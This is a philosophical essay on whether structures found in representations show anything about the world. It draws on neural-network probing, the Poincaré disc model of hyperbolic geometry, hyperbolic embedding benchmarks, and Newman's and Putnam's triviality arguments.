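# Does finding an abstract structure in a representation show that the structure holds of the world?

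## What is being inferred from what

In both mathematics and machine learning, we represent a thing by using the elements and relations of something else to stand in for its own. Mathematicians model one geometry inside another. Researchers who examine neural networks, the trained programs behind current AI, find arrangements of numbers inside them that match game boards, maps of the earth and the cycle of the months. Either kind of finding invites the inference that because the structure is in the model, the world must have it too. Philosophers of science have long discussed such inferences under the names of scientific representation and the applicability of mathematics. In the case of neural networks, some hold that a representation by itself carries no information about empirical data, while others hold that the structure a successful learner comes to represent is good evidence of structure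 in whatever it learned from.

### Structures, maps and networks

A structure is a set of elements together with relations among them, such as an order, a distance or a rule of succession. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) writes it as a pair ⟨U, R⟩, where U is the set of elements and R the relations on it. A structure does not include what the elements are or what the relations mean, so "standing next to" is just the list of pairs of elements that are next to each other. Twelve children in a ring and the twelve hours on a dial therefore have the same structure if the only relation considered is being neighbours.

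A structure-preserving map assigns the elements of one structure to items elsewhere so that the chosen relations still hold. If it pairs the elements one to one, and a relation holds on one side exactly when its partner holds on the other, mathematicians call it an isomorphism. Looser versions keep only some of the relations, and the general name is "morphism". An embedding is a structure-preserving map that places distinct elements at distinct points of a space. Whether a map counts as structure-preserving depends on which relations are chosen. The map of the London Underground, for example, preserves the order of stations along each line but not most of the distances between them.

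A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them step by step until the network predicts a body of data well. Given an input such as a word or an image, the trained network computes long lists of other numbers, called activations, on the way to its output. A list of numbers is a vector, and one can treat it as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. The space in which a trained network places its inputs is its learned embedding space. Machine-learning researchers also call the vector itself an "embedding", even when no one has shown that it preserves a relation.

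To find out what the activations encode, a researcher trains a probe, a small model that takes the activations and predicts a chosen property, such as the latitude of a named city. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations. For quantities, the usual score is R², the share of the variation that the prediction accounts for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the mean. Probes have to be small because, as *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) points out, if a probe can approximate any function, a good score may come from the power of the probe and not from the representation. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) calls this the attribution problem and says it remains even with the control tasks Hewitt and Liang devised to measure a probe's complexity. But a linear probe will miss whatever the activations encode in a curved form.

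In an intervention, the researcher changes the activations and checks whether the output changes as the supposed representation implies. Atticus Geiger and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, describe a simple case in their May 2026 statement *The World Inside Neural Networks*. They trained a network on pictures of "mountain car", a standard toy problem in which a car rolls about in a valley. The network had to predict the next picture from the car's current state and a random push to the left or right. The vectors for pictures of the car at different positions formed a string, with neighbouring positions side by side. When the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the string and moved the activations along it, the car in the predicted picture moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they moved the activations along a straight line between two positions,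 the picture became garbled along the way or the car jumped to another spot. They describe the network as a world model, meaning an internal representation of the states and rules of whatever generates a model's data.

### Three claims

Statements of the form "researchers found structure X in representation Y" can support quite different conclusions, and each needs its own evidence.

The existence claim is that a structure-preserving map into a given space exists. A proof or an explicit construction settles it and requires neither a network nor observations.

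The claim about the model is that, once trained, it encodes the structure and uses it. A probe that succeeds on inputs it was not fitted to provides some evidence that the model encodes the structure. It provides little evidence that the model uses the structure, because activations can contain information that the rest of the network never uses. Testing for use requires an intervention, which *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) treats as an important check on any probing result.

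The claim about the world is that the source of the data has the structure, and that reasoning with the structure therefore gives true conclusions about new data. Anyone who says that a structure "applies to real-world inference" is making this claim. Evidence for it has to include measurements that were not used to find the structure.

In the mountain-car experiment, all three claims happen to be true. A smooth curve can always be drawn through a finite set of distinct points, so finding one is not a discovery. The intervention is good evidence that the network uses the curve to keep track of the car. The car's position really is a single, continuously varying quantity, but the researchers already knew that from the simulator's rules. The experiment therefore shows a network recovering a known structure, but it does not yet show how far to trust a network that presents an unknown one.

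It is especially easy to confuse claims about the data with claims about the world. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* observes that the literature on probing does not always separate "world" from "data". A language model is trained on sentences about cities and months, so a structure in its activations may belong to the cities and months or only to the way people write about them.

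### Twelve names on a clock face

Suppose someone picks twelve names at random from a telephone directory and writes one at each hour of a clock face. This arrangement exists, but so do 19,958,399 other ways of placing the same names in a ring, counting rotations and mirror images as the same arrangement. If one person's height is missing from the records, someone could guess it by averaging the heights of the two neighbours on the dial. Because height is unrelated to the placement, the expected squared error is σ²(1 + 1/2), where σ² is the variance of height in the population. Averaging the heights of all eleven other people gives a smaller error, σ²(1 + 1/11), so using the circle makes the guess worse.

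Suppose the twelve months are now written on the dial in calendar order, and a town's average temperature follows an idealised yearly curve, T = 11 − 7 cos(2πk/12) degrees Celsius, with k = 0 for January. If April's temperature is withheld, we can estimate it by averaging those of its neighbours, March (7.5) and May (14.5), which gives the true value of 11. If December's is withheld instead, November (7.5) and January (4.0) give 5.75, against a true value of about 4.9. The average of the other eleven months would give about 11.6. December tests the ring in particular, because January is at the opposite end of a straight list of the months.

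Putting the months in a ring does not by itself let us estimate a month's temperature from its neighbours. An alphabetical ring is just as real as the calendar one, but it puts July, at 18 degrees, between January and June, whose average is about 10.5. The calendar ring works because calendar order follows the earth's path round the sun, and in most places the sun's height in the sky governs the temperature. In a town near the equator, where the monthly averages hardly differ, the same ring would predict almost nothing about them. So a claim about the world always concerns a particular quantity, and "the months are a circle" is incomplete until someone specifies which relations among the months the circle should match. It also matters that the months were placed without using temperatures. If someone had arranged them to fit a full table of temperatures, recovering a value from that table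 would have proved nothing.

### The sceptical argument

The sceptic's case generalises from the telephone directory.

1. Whether a structure-preserving map into a given space exists is a mathematical question, and often the answer is yes whatever the items are like.
2. A map that exists whatever the items are like is compatible with every result that a new measurement on them could give.
3. Such a map therefore cannot favour one result over another.
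4. To infer a result, one needs a further premise that links the structure to the quantity measured. For the months, this is the premise that temperature changes little from one month to the next.
5. Only measurements, or knowledge that itself rests on measurements, can support that further premise.

The existence of a representation therefore does not, by itself, justify any inference about empirical data. If a map M exists by mathematical necessity, then P(M) = 1 and P(H | M) = P(H) for any hypothesis H about the world, so learning that M exists should not change anyone's confidence in H.

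Waszek quotes the philosopher Carl Hempel, who in 1945 compared mathematics to a juice extractor, which can yield "no more juice of factual information than is contained in the assumptions". Hempel added that it may well yield more than anyone had expected.

The first of the five premises needs the most care, because of the word "often". Philosophers have proved that a map can almost always be found if one may define the relations after placing the items, but it can be hard to find one when measurements fix the relations beforehand. Twelve towns have 66 distances between them, while twelve points on a flat sheet have only 21 numbers to adjust (two coordinates each, less three for shifting and turning the sheet). If the 66 measured distances still fit on the sheet, that tells us something about the towns. We can then measure a thirteenth town's distances to three towns that do not lie on one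 line and predict its distances to the other nine. I think the sceptic's answer to this is correct as far as it goes, but it narrows the thesis.

The facts came from the 66 measurements, and inferring anything about the thirteenth town requires the premise that it also lies on the sheet. A representation still adds no facts of its own, but it may carry many that somebody or something put into it.

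### The argument from training

Those who take the opposite view start from how the representation came about. An analyst picked the sceptic's dial from some twenty million possible placements, but nobody picked the arrangement inside a trained network. It resulted from training, which changed the parameters in whatever direction improved prediction.

Goodfire's statement gives a causal argument. Goodfire writes that all training data "is downstream of our heavily structured reality". A network has to model an enormous amount of this data with a large but finite number of parameters, and Goodfire argues that this pressure forces it to develop internal geometries that reproduce the structure of the outer world. Its example is the months. January is near February and December and far from June and July, so nearby months tend to appear in similar contexts in text. A language model that captures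 those regularities efficiently ends up with the months arranged in a cycle.

The argument is an inference to the best explanation. The network predicts well, and no one built the cycle into it. It could have arranged its representations in many other ways, so coincidence is a poor explanation. A cyclic structure in the source of the data would explain both the network's success and the shape of its representation. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) connects this argument with structural realism, the view in philosophy of science that successful theories capture real structures in nature even when their account of the objects changes. Anti-realists answer that representations are instruments for prediction. The paper also draws a testable consequence from realism, which is that networks of different designs should converge on the same patterns if they are discovering real ones.

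The argument from training answers the charge of arbitrariness, but it still needs the sceptic's further premise. Predicting successfully already involves contact with data, so the argument amounts to proposing that training supplies the link between structure and measurement. The remaining disagreement is over how much of that link training supplies.

The network's success counts in favour of a structure only if the network uses that structure to make its predictions. The claim about the model must therefore be established before the claim about the world, and here Goodfire's researchers offer more than an analogy. In a companion post, Wurgaft, Rager and Kowal stress that the geometry of a network's activations need not match the geometry of its behaviour at all, since a path through the activations could produce messy and unrelated changes in output. In the tasks they tried, the two corresponded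 closely.

Training rewards a language model for predicting its training data, so its success is success with text. The passage on months offers no temperatures or other measurements from outside text. People write about December and January in similar contexts, which is itself a fact about the world, and the ring may be good evidence for it. Drawing conclusions about the weather from the ring requires assuming that the writing follows the seasons, which is plausible for months. If most writers are mistaken about a topic, the same training pressure would favour a faithful representation of their mistake.

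### Where the dispute arises

Bueno and Colyvan (2011), in *An Inferential Conception of the Application of Mathematics*, divide the application of mathematics into three steps, which helps to locate the disagreement. Immersion maps the empirical situation into a convenient mathematical structure. Derivation draws consequences within the mathematics. Interpretation maps those consequences back to the situation, though not always by reversing the original mapping.

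*Mathematics is not the only language in the book of nature* (Nguyen and Frigg 2017) illustrates these steps with a population of rabbits that is observed to double with each generation, every six months. Immersion represents the rabbits as a number and their breeding as the rule nₜ₊₁ = 2nₜ. Derivation doubles 2 four times to get 32. Interpretation translates this result into 32 rabbits after two years. The rule also implies that the population will grow forever, which is false because food and space run out. Nguyen and Frigg therefore use "apply" neutrally and call an application *successful* only if its conclusions are true. The existence claim gives at most an application in the neutral sense, whereas the claim about the world asserts a successful one.

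In *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning* (1991), Swoyer argues that a structural representation depends on a structure it shares with the thing it represents. He says it is valuable because it allows surrogative reasoning, in which we reason directly about the representation to draw conclusions about the thing. This isn't possible when the representation rests on stipulation alone, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a salt shaker that people at a dinner table agree will stand for Madagascar, since nobody learns anything about Madagascar by studying the shaker.

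The sceptic wants to see Swoyer's common structure established, and Contessa draws a distinction in *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning* that shows why. A surrogative inference is valid if it follows from the representation under its standard interpretation, and sound if its conclusion is also true. For example, one can validly infer from a 1930s map of the London Underground that no direct train runs between Euston and Oxford Circus, but the inference is unsound today because the Victoria line connects them. One has to check the railway to find the error, since studying the old map more closely would not reveal it.

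Neither side objects to derivation. Adding up steps round a circle is sound mathematics whether the circle holds months or names from a directory. They disagree about immersion. Bueno and Colyvan themselves concede that the world "does not come equipped with a set of objects" and relations, and that the modeller must begin with what they call an assumed structure, which may be revised in light of later results. Nguyen and Frigg reply that this leaves the origin of the structure unexplained. Their example is a molecule of methane, which has one carbon atom bonded to four hydrogen atoms. If the atoms are the elements and the bonds are the relation, the structure has five elements, one of which is related to all the others. If the bonds are the elements and sharing an atom is the relation, the structure has four elements, each related to every other. Both descriptions are chemically correct,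 but the two structures are not isomorphic.

The argument from training draws its strength from the claim that a network carries out the immersion itself in learning to fit data, so the structure is no longer merely assumed. But a researcher who reports a circle inside a network has performed a second immersion, from the activations into the geometry of a circle. This one again depends on the analyst's choices about which words to feed in, which few of the network's many dimensions to plot, and which relations to compare. A network may have learned something real about the months, while the circle looks so neat partly because of how the analyst plotted it.

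The effects of a bad immersion appear at interpretation, when someone carries a derived result back to the target and compares it with a fresh measurement. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord include a related requirement in their definition of scientific representation, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An inference from model to target is scientifically justified only if the model's values came from measurements of the target and nothing else known defeats the inference. A language model's ring of months gets its values from text. Whether that counts as measuring the months depends on what someone uses the ring to infer. Text clearly provides a measurement of how people write about the seasons, but it provides only a second-hand measurement of the temperature of a withheld month.

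## Hyperbolic geometry inside flat space

Nineteenth-century geometers produced the standard example of one structure represented inside another when they drew hyperbolic geometry, which is curved, on a flat sheet. This proved that a structure with this geometry exists mathematically, but physicists needed other means to find out whether physical space has that geometry.

### The parallel postulate and the Poincaré disc

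Euclid derived his geometry from a short list of axioms. One of them, the parallel postulate, amounts to saying that exactly one straight line through a point off a given straight line never meets the given line. Mathematicians tried for centuries to prove it from the other axioms. Early in the nineteenth century, Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai instead developed a geometry in which it is false. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré explains in *Poincaré on non-Euclidean geometry* (1902) that Lobachevsky assumed several parallels pass through the point, kept Euclid's other axioms, and derived a series of theorems without reaching a contradiction. In this geometry, called hyperbolic, the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees, by an amount proportional to the triangle's area, and enlarging a figure changes its shape.

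The theorems never run out, however, so Lobachevsky might have stopped just short of a contradiction. A model removes that doubt. In the model now known as the Poincaré disc, the "points" are the points inside a circle of radius 1 on a flat sheet, without the rim. The model changes the meaning of length:

ds² = 4(dx² + dy²)/(1 − x² − y²)²

Here dx and dy are the two components of a tiny step, and ds is its length in the model. At a distance r from the centre, a step of ordinary length δ has length 2δ/(1 − r²) in the model. That is twice its ordinary length at the centre, about 10.5 times at r = 0.9 and about 100 times at r = 0.99. Adding up the steps from the centre outwards gives a distance of ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which is 2.9 at r = 0.9 and 5.3 at r = 0.99, and grows without limit towards the rim.

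A straight line in the disc follows the shortest path between any two of its points. Because steps near the rim are so long, this path usually bends towards the centre. It is an arc of a circle that meets the rim at right angles, or part of a diameter if the two points line up with the centre. Angles in the disc keep their ordinary size.

The parallel postulate fails here. Take the horizontal diameter as the given line and (0, ½) as the point. The circle with centre (0, 5/4) and radius 3/4 passes through that point, crosses the rim at right angles and does not meet the diameter. The same is true of every circle with centre (t, 5/4) and radius √(t² + 9/16), where t is between −1 and 1. So infinitely many "straight lines" pass through the point without meeting the given one.

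### What the model proves

Suppose someone derived a contradiction from the axioms of hyperbolic geometry. We could translate every line of the derivation by replacing "point" with "point inside the disc", "straight line" with "arc that meets the rim at right angles", and "length" with the formula above. Each hyperbolic axiom would become a theorem of Euclidean geometry about circles, and the logical steps would remain valid because they do not depend on what the words refer to. The translated derivation would therefore end in a contradiction within Euclidean geometry. So if Euclidean geometry is consistent, hyperbolic geometry is too. This also means that nobody can prove the parallel postulate from Euclid's other axioms, because the disc satisfies all of those axioms but not the postulate.

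Poincaré credits the two-dimensional argument to Eugenio Beltrami and gives his own version for three dimensions. He compares it to translating a German text with a dictionary and adds that several dictionaries would work. The round rim therefore comes from the choice of dictionary, not from hyperbolic geometry.

The proof requires no measurement and would hold whatever physical space was like. A millimetre ruler does not shrink when someone slides it towards the rim of a disc drawn on paper, so the paper has not become hyperbolic. Conversely, three-dimensional hyperbolic space contains curved surfaces, called horospheres, on which Euclid's plane geometry holds exactly. If the disc were evidence that physical space is hyperbolic, the horosphere would be equally good evidence that it is Euclidean.

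### What an empirical claim adds

Albert Einstein discussed this gap in "Geometry and Experience", a January 1921 lecture to the Prussian Academy of Sciences that appears in *Sidelights on Relativity*. He separates "purely axiomatic geometry", in which words such as "point" and "straight line" have no content beyond the axioms, from "practical geometry". We get practical geometry by adding a statement about physical things to the axioms, for example that solid bodies fit together as bodies do in three-dimensional Euclidean geometry. Geometry then becomes a natural science, which observation can refute. Physicists who measure over long distances also rely on the law that light travels in straight lines.

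Once "straight line" means the path of a light ray and "length" means the number of times a rod fits, the angle sum of a triangle can be measured. In a hyperbolic space, the sum falls short of 180 degrees by the triangle's area divided by R², in radians, where R is a length that fixes how strongly the space curves. (The disc's formula sets R to 1.) If surveyors sighted between three stations 100 kilometres apart and R were as small as the earth's radius, the shortfall would be about 22 seconds of arc, which a good surveying instrument can detect. If R were one light year, no instrument could detect the shortfall. An angle sum of 180 degrees, within measurement error, therefore rules out strong curvature but not weak curvature.

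The rule that ties rods to lengths rests on an empirical assumption. Einstein states it as the principle that if two lengths marked on solid bodies are equal once and anywhere, they are equal always and everywhere. As evidence for the corresponding principle about clocks, he points out that atoms of the same chemical element emit light at the same sharply defined frequencies, which they could not do if their rates depended on where they had been. Such principles are the kind of further premise that the sceptic asked for.

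### Is the choice of geometry a convention?

Poincaré thought that no measurement could decide between geometries, because we experiment only on material objects, never on ideal lines, and no material object is perfectly rigid. He concluded that the axioms of geometry are "definitions in disguise" and that asking whether Euclidean geometry is true is like asking whether the metric system is true. In his view, experience guides our choice of geometry but leaves it free, and we choose Euclid's because it is the simplest and suits the solid bodies we handle.

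*Science and Hypothesis*, the book that contains this chapter, illustrates this freedom with an example from astronomy. As the earth moves round the sun, a star appears to shift against the background, and the size of this shift is its parallax. In Euclidean space, the parallax shrinks towards zero for very distant stars. In Lobachevsky's geometry it would never fall below a certain positive value, and in the geometry of a sphere it could be negative. If astronomers found negative parallaxes, they could give up Euclidean geometry, or keep it and conclude that light does not travel in exactly straight lines.

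The same book describes an imaginary world inside a large sphere. The temperature at each point is proportional to 1 − r², where r is the distance from the centre as a fraction of the sphere's radius, so it falls to absolute zero at the edge. Every object's length is proportional to its temperature and changes as soon as the object moves. Inhabitants who measure distances with a rod will arrive at the distance formula of the Poincaré disc, extended to three dimensions, and may well decide that their space is hyperbolic. An outsider could reply that the space is flat and the rods shrink towards the edge. Both accounts give the same results for every measurement with rods.

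Einstein summarizes Poincaré's position as the claim that geometry (G) predicts nothing alone, and only the sum of geometry and the laws of physics (P) can be tested against experience, so one may choose any G and adjust P to match. Einstein agrees in principle, but replies that in practice physicists can determine the state of a measuring rod precisely enough for it to stand in for the rigid body of geometry. He adds that he could not have arrived at the theory of relativity without treating rods this way. Moving rods contract along their direction of motion, so in a rotating frame of reference they do not fit together as Euclid's geometry requires. Someone determined to keep Euclid's geometry would have attributed the mismatch to the rods rather than to the geometry.

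In a 1949 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Einstein’s Philosophy of Science*, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach argues that the choice of geometry is arbitrary only until someone defines congruence, meaning which lengths count as equal. After that, which geometry holds is an empirical question. Two theories that differ only in this definition are equivalent descriptions, like the same measurement in inches and in centimetres. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Reichenbach (1891—1953)*, he held that physicists compare physics, definitions and geometry together with observation, and that the combination that passes includes a non-Euclidean geometry of physical space.

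Einstein answered in the same 1949 volume with an invented dialogue. His "Reichenbach" has to admit that rods expand with heat and that correcting for this requires physics, so every test of geometry also tests some physics. If so, it is hard to single out one definition as conventional and treat the rest as fact. Einstein's argument seems stronger on this point, because a definition of congruence based on a corrected rod already relies on the theory that supplies the corrections.

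The dispute makes little difference to predictions. Einstein describes a test with small paper discs of equal size. On a plane, six of them fit exactly round a seventh, and the pattern continues for ever, while on a globe it breaks down. In a hyperbolic plane with R = 1, six discs of radius ½ would leave a gap of about 44 degrees round the seventh. The inhabitants of Poincaré's heated world would find that gap whether they explained it by the geometry of space or by the paper shrinking. Even if they chose the geometry by convention, they would need physics that, combined with it, predicted the gap.

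### Fitting distances into a space

Researchers who embed data in a hyperbolic space face a similar question, but they work with a table of distances instead of rods. The items might be species on an evolutionary tree, where the distance between two species is the number of links between them. The data fix these distances before anyone chooses a space, so the fit avoids the mathematician Max Newman's objection that one can find almost any structure if one can choose the relations afterwards.

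*Hyperbolic Graph Neural Networks Under the Microscope* (Naddeo, Linkerhägner and colleagues, 2026) uses distortion to measure how well a placement preserves a table of distances. Each pair of items has a ratio, which is their distance in the space divided by their distance in the table. The distortion is the largest of these ratios divided by the smallest. It equals 1 when the placement multiplies all distances by the same factor, and is greater otherwise.

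Jean Bourgain proved in 1985 that any table of distances among n items that obeys the triangle inequality (no detour is shorter than the direct distance) fits into a Euclidean space with distortion of order log n. The triangle inequality is the only condition, though the space may need many dimensions. Finding a Euclidean embedding with distortion of that order therefore gives no information about the items, because any other n items that meet this condition would have one too.

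In 2011 Rik Sarkar proved that any tree fits into the hyperbolic plane with distortion as close to 1 as one likes. A star with three leaves shows the contrast with flat space. Its centre is joined to each leaf by a link of length 1, and every route between leaves runs through the centre, so the leaves are 2 apart. Katsman and Gilbert (2024), in *Shedding Light on Problems with Hyperbolic Graph Learning*, draw this star on a flat plane with its links at 120 degrees. The leaves are then √3 (about 1.73) apart, which gives a distortion of 2/√3 (about 1.155).

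Extra dimensions do not help. Put the centre at the origin and let a, b and c be the positions of the leaves. Then

|a − b|² + |b − c|² + |c − a|² = 3(|a|² + |b|² + |c|²) − |a + b + c|²

If the longest link has length L, the right-hand side is at most 9L², so at least one pair of leaves is no more than √3·L apart. In the table, their distance is twice the length of a link, so the distortion is at least 2/√3 in any Euclidean space.

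In the hyperbolic plane, if the links have length 5 and again meet at 120 degrees, the distance d between two leaves satisfies cosh d = cosh²5 + ½ sinh²5, which gives d ≈ 9.71. A perfect fit would need 10, so the distortion is about 1.03. With links of length 20, the leaves lie 39.71 apart instead of 40, and the distortion drops to 1.007. The shortfall stays at about 0.29 as the links get longer, so it becomes a smaller fraction of the distance. On a flat sheet, the error grows in proportion to the links, so lengthening them doesn't reduce the distortion.

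The hyperbolic plane can come close to preserving all of the star's distances but cannot preserve them exactly, as Katsman and Gilbert write that it can. The distance between two leaves equals the length of the route through the centre only if the centre lies on the straight line between them, and that cannot be true of all three pairs at once.

For a larger tree, Sarkar's construction repeats this step at every node. There is room for all the branches because the circumference of a hyperbolic circle is 2π sinh r, which grows exponentially with the radius r. At r = 5 it is about 466, against 31 on a flat sheet. Long links can exceed a computer's numerical precision, however. Beyond a distance of about 37 from the centre, points in the Poincaré disc lie so close to the rim that ordinary sixteen-digit arithmetic rounds them onto it.

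A good fit is informative only if a bad fit was possible. If we already know that the items form a tree, Sarkar's theorem guarantees a good fit in the hyperbolic plane, so we learn nothing about them from finding one. If we have only a table of measured distances, a near-perfect fit in two dimensions rules out many alternatives, such as a large three-dimensional lattice. But it does not show that the items branch, because small regions of the hyperbolic plane are almost flat (the angles of a triangle with sides of 0.01 fall short of 180 degrees by about 0.0025), so an ordinary flat map also fits well if it is drawn very small. Evidence for branching requires that flat space with the same number of dimensions fits worse after an equally careful search.

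### Hyperbolic embeddings of data

The comparison that made hyperbolic embeddings popular did not meet that requirement. In *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations*, Nickel and Kiela (2017) embedded the nouns of WordNet, a hierarchical database of English words in which "dog" falls under "mammal" and "mammal" under "animal". They started every noun near the centre of a Poincaré ball, the disc's counterpart in more dimensions, and moved the nouns until related ones lay close together. For each noun, they then ranked the others by distance and scored how near the top its WordNet ancestors came. In five dimensions, the hyperbolic embedding scored 82.3% and the Euclidean one 2.4%. The Euclidean embedding reached only 16.8% even with 200 dimensions.

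Bansal and Benton (2021), in *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph*, repeated the experiment with the released code and tuned the learning rate separately for each geometry. These are the scores in per cent:

| Dimensions | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, Nickel and Kiela | 2.4 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 14.0 | 16.2 | 16.8 |
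| Euclidean, Bansal and Benton | 2.7 | 4.5 | 11.2 | 88.9 | 91.7 | 92.2 |
| Hyperbolic, Bansal and Benton | 85.6 | 88.7 | 89.1 | 89.3 | 89.2 | 89.3 |

The hyperbolic advantage is real and very large up to 20 dimensions, but disappears from 50 dimensions on. Bansal and Benton suspect that the original experiment confined the Euclidean points to a ball of radius 1, a limit required in the Poincaré ball but not in flat space. When they imposed this limit themselves, they got scores close to the published ones.

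This test also measures only whether an embedding can reproduce the relations it was trained on. Nickel and Kiela ran a second test on withheld relations, which bears more directly on reasoning about new data. At 200 dimensions, the hyperbolic embedding scored 85.5% and the Euclidean one 49.0%. Bansal and Benton did not repeat this second test, so the Euclidean figure is too uncertain to rely on.

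Katsman and Gilbert found the same kind of handicap in an influential comparison of neural networks that learn from graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links. Two lines of code had squeezed the inputs of a simple Euclidean network into the unit ball. When they removed those lines, the network's score at predicting links in a tree-shaped graph of disease transmission rose from 72.6 to 98.7 out of 100. It then did as well as or better than the hyperbolic models, even though it did not use the graph.

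More recent comparisons have taken more care with the Euclidean models. Naddeo and colleagues gave both geometries equal tuning budgets. They trained networks to place the nodes of a graph so that distances in the learned space predicted the number of links separating two nodes, then tested them on pairs held back from training. On a tree of 781 nodes, the hyperbolic networks made much smaller errors in three dimensions, but the Euclidean ones had caught up by 128 dimensions. On a square grid of 784 nodes, the Euclidean networks did better at every dimension tested. One hyperbolic network could adjust the curvature of its space, which ended up almost flat on the grid.

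They then shuffled the target distances among the pairs of nodes in the tree. The graph was as tree-like as before, but the hyperbolic advantage disappeared. The alphabetical ring of months failed to predict temperatures for much the same reason.

Naddeo and colleagues got mixed results on practical tasks for the same reason. On link prediction, the best hyperbolic network beat the best Euclidean graph network by 4.7 points on the disease data and 1.6 points on a network of airports, and the two were close on most of the less tree-like graphs. Hyperbolic space brought no reliable gain for sorting nodes into categories, even on the disease tree, because categories have no distances between them for a geometry to match. The 4.7-point lead calls for some caution, since a plain network that didn't use the graph again did at least as well as any of the others. The hyperbolic networks beat it only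 after the researchers added noise to the nodes' other features.

Elsewhere the margins are small or the winner depends on the measure. *Hierarchical Retrieval* (2025) reports that when 16-dimensional embeddings were used to look up WordNet entries, hyperbolic space found 45.4% of the right ones, against 43.0% for flat space with standard training. *Elastic Representations via Hyperbolic Geometry* (2026) compresses the output of existing networks. In its tests, hyperbolic space did better at classification and clustering, especially at 32 dimensions, while carefully tuned flat space did slightly better at retrieval. The retrieval comparison may be unfair to hyperbolic space, because standard retrieval software discards a vector's distance from the origin, which is where a hyperbolic embedding stores much of its information.

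The most direct evidence that curvature improves performance comes from experiments that vary it. *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) trained simulated robots to reach goals by trial and error, and the hyperbolic versions had a higher average success rate than the flat versions on all eight tasks. On two of the mazes, reducing the curvature almost to zero lowered the hyperbolic versions' performance to that of the flat ones, so the advantage on those mazes came from the curvature and not from some other difference in design.

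Flo and Grossmann (2026), in *Hyperbolic Latent Geometry for Tree-Structured Prototype Networks*, tested a human-made hierarchy, a family tree of painting styles. They sorted 81,446 paintings into 27 styles by giving each style a point in the learned space, in 2 to 64 dimensions, and nudging the points to match the tree. Classification was more accurate in flat space (65.9% against 60.6%). Hyperbolic space was better for placing paintings near those of closely related styles, but not in two dimensions, where we would expect its greatest advantage given Sarkar's theorem. The comparison across dimensions also somewhat favored hyperbolic space, because it used the best of several curvatures for each dimension.

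Neither geometry consistently matched the whole tree better, and the result depended on which tree was used as the standard. Art historians offer several family trees, and Flo and Grossmann built two more from the features that image-recognition networks compute. Distances in their hand-built tree correlated at only about 0.1 with those in either computed tree. Because hyperbolic space can fit any tree, a good fit does not show which of these is the history of painting.

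## Mapping any structure onto any system

Hyperbolic space can fit any tree, and anyone who is also free to choose the relations can fit any structure to any collection with enough members. Max Newman raised this objection against Bertrand Russell in 1928, and Hilary Putnam later used a similar argument to argue that a rock carries out every computation. In 2025, machine-learning researchers proved a related theorem about neural networks.

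### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell argued that we know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions. He assumed that different perceptions have different causes, and inferred that the relations among perceptions match relations among their causes, though we cannot tell what the relations among the causes are.

Newman replied that this would be knowledge of almost nothing. Given any structure W and any collection with as many members as W has elements, we can pair each member with a different element however we like. We can then define a relation that holds between two members exactly when W's relation holds between their partners, which makes the pairing an isomorphism by definition. A relation in this sense is only a list of pairs, and every such list exists, so the collection has the structure W whatever its members are like. The claim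 that it has this structure could be false only if it had the wrong number of members.

Lisbon, Madrid, Paris, Berlin and Warsaw can be listed in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways, and each list defines an order in which one city "precedes" another if it appears earlier. So 120 different relations make it true that some relation arranges the cities in a line, and the same would hold for any five things.

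The statement gains content when someone defines the relation independently of the list. If "precedes" means "lies further east than", the list Warsaw, Berlin, Paris, Madrid, Lisbon is correct and the other 119 are wrong. Any quantity that differs from city to city produces an order, so the existence of an order is not a discovery, but agreement between two separately defined relations is. The sun reaches its highest point four minutes later for every degree further west, so solar noon comes to the five cities in the same order, over about two hours, whereas an alphabetical list would give the wrong order.

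Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman. He wrote that he had not really meant that we know only structure, and had always assumed that perceptions and physical events belong to one continuous space and time.

### Putnam's rock

A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton.

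His example is a machine that alternates between two states for seven minutes, A B A B A B A. The exact physical condition of a rock never repeats, because its surroundings keep changing it slightly. He labels the rock's conditions in the seven successive minutes s₁ to s₇, then defines "A" as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and "B" as "s₂, s₄ or s₆". The rock is then in A whenever the machine is in A, and since each condition leads to the next by the laws of physics, being in A causes the rock to go into B. The same method works for the run of any other automaton.

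David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that an implementation must also cover transitions that did not occur. A turnstile implements the rule "if it is locked and someone inserts a coin, it unlocks" even on a day when nobody comes. Putnam's definitions cover only the seven conditions that the rock went through, so they leave open what it would have done under other conditions.

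Chalmers then showed that this requirement is still too weak for automata that take no input. Suppose the rock contains one part that runs like a clock and another that stays where it is set, like a dial. One dial position can stand for the run that took place, and others can stand for runs that start from the remaining states. Every transition in the automaton's table then has a physical counterpart that would reliably occur.

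His solution was to describe a machine's state as a combination of several components and require each to correspond to a separate part of the object. A machine with 20 two-way switches has 1,048,576 combined states, and the parts corresponding to the switches would have to go from each of these states to the correct next one. A rock is very unlikely to have 20 parts that do this.

David Lewis gave a more general reply to such arguments in papers published in 1983 and 1984. He held that some properties and relations are more natural than others because they mark real similarities between things. Mass and distance are highly natural, while being in "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" is not. The claim that the rock's natural states follow the machine's rule could easily be false. Newman had considered admitting only "important" relations but rejected the idea as absurd, because importance would then have to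 be a basic feature of the world. Lewis accepted that naturalness is such a feature.

Lewis's reply explains how a claim about structure can be false, but not how to find out which relations are natural. In practice, scientists judge this largely by whether a relation supports predictions, as longitude helps predict the time of solar noon. Testing those predictions takes measurements, so the sceptic's demand for an empirical premise remains.

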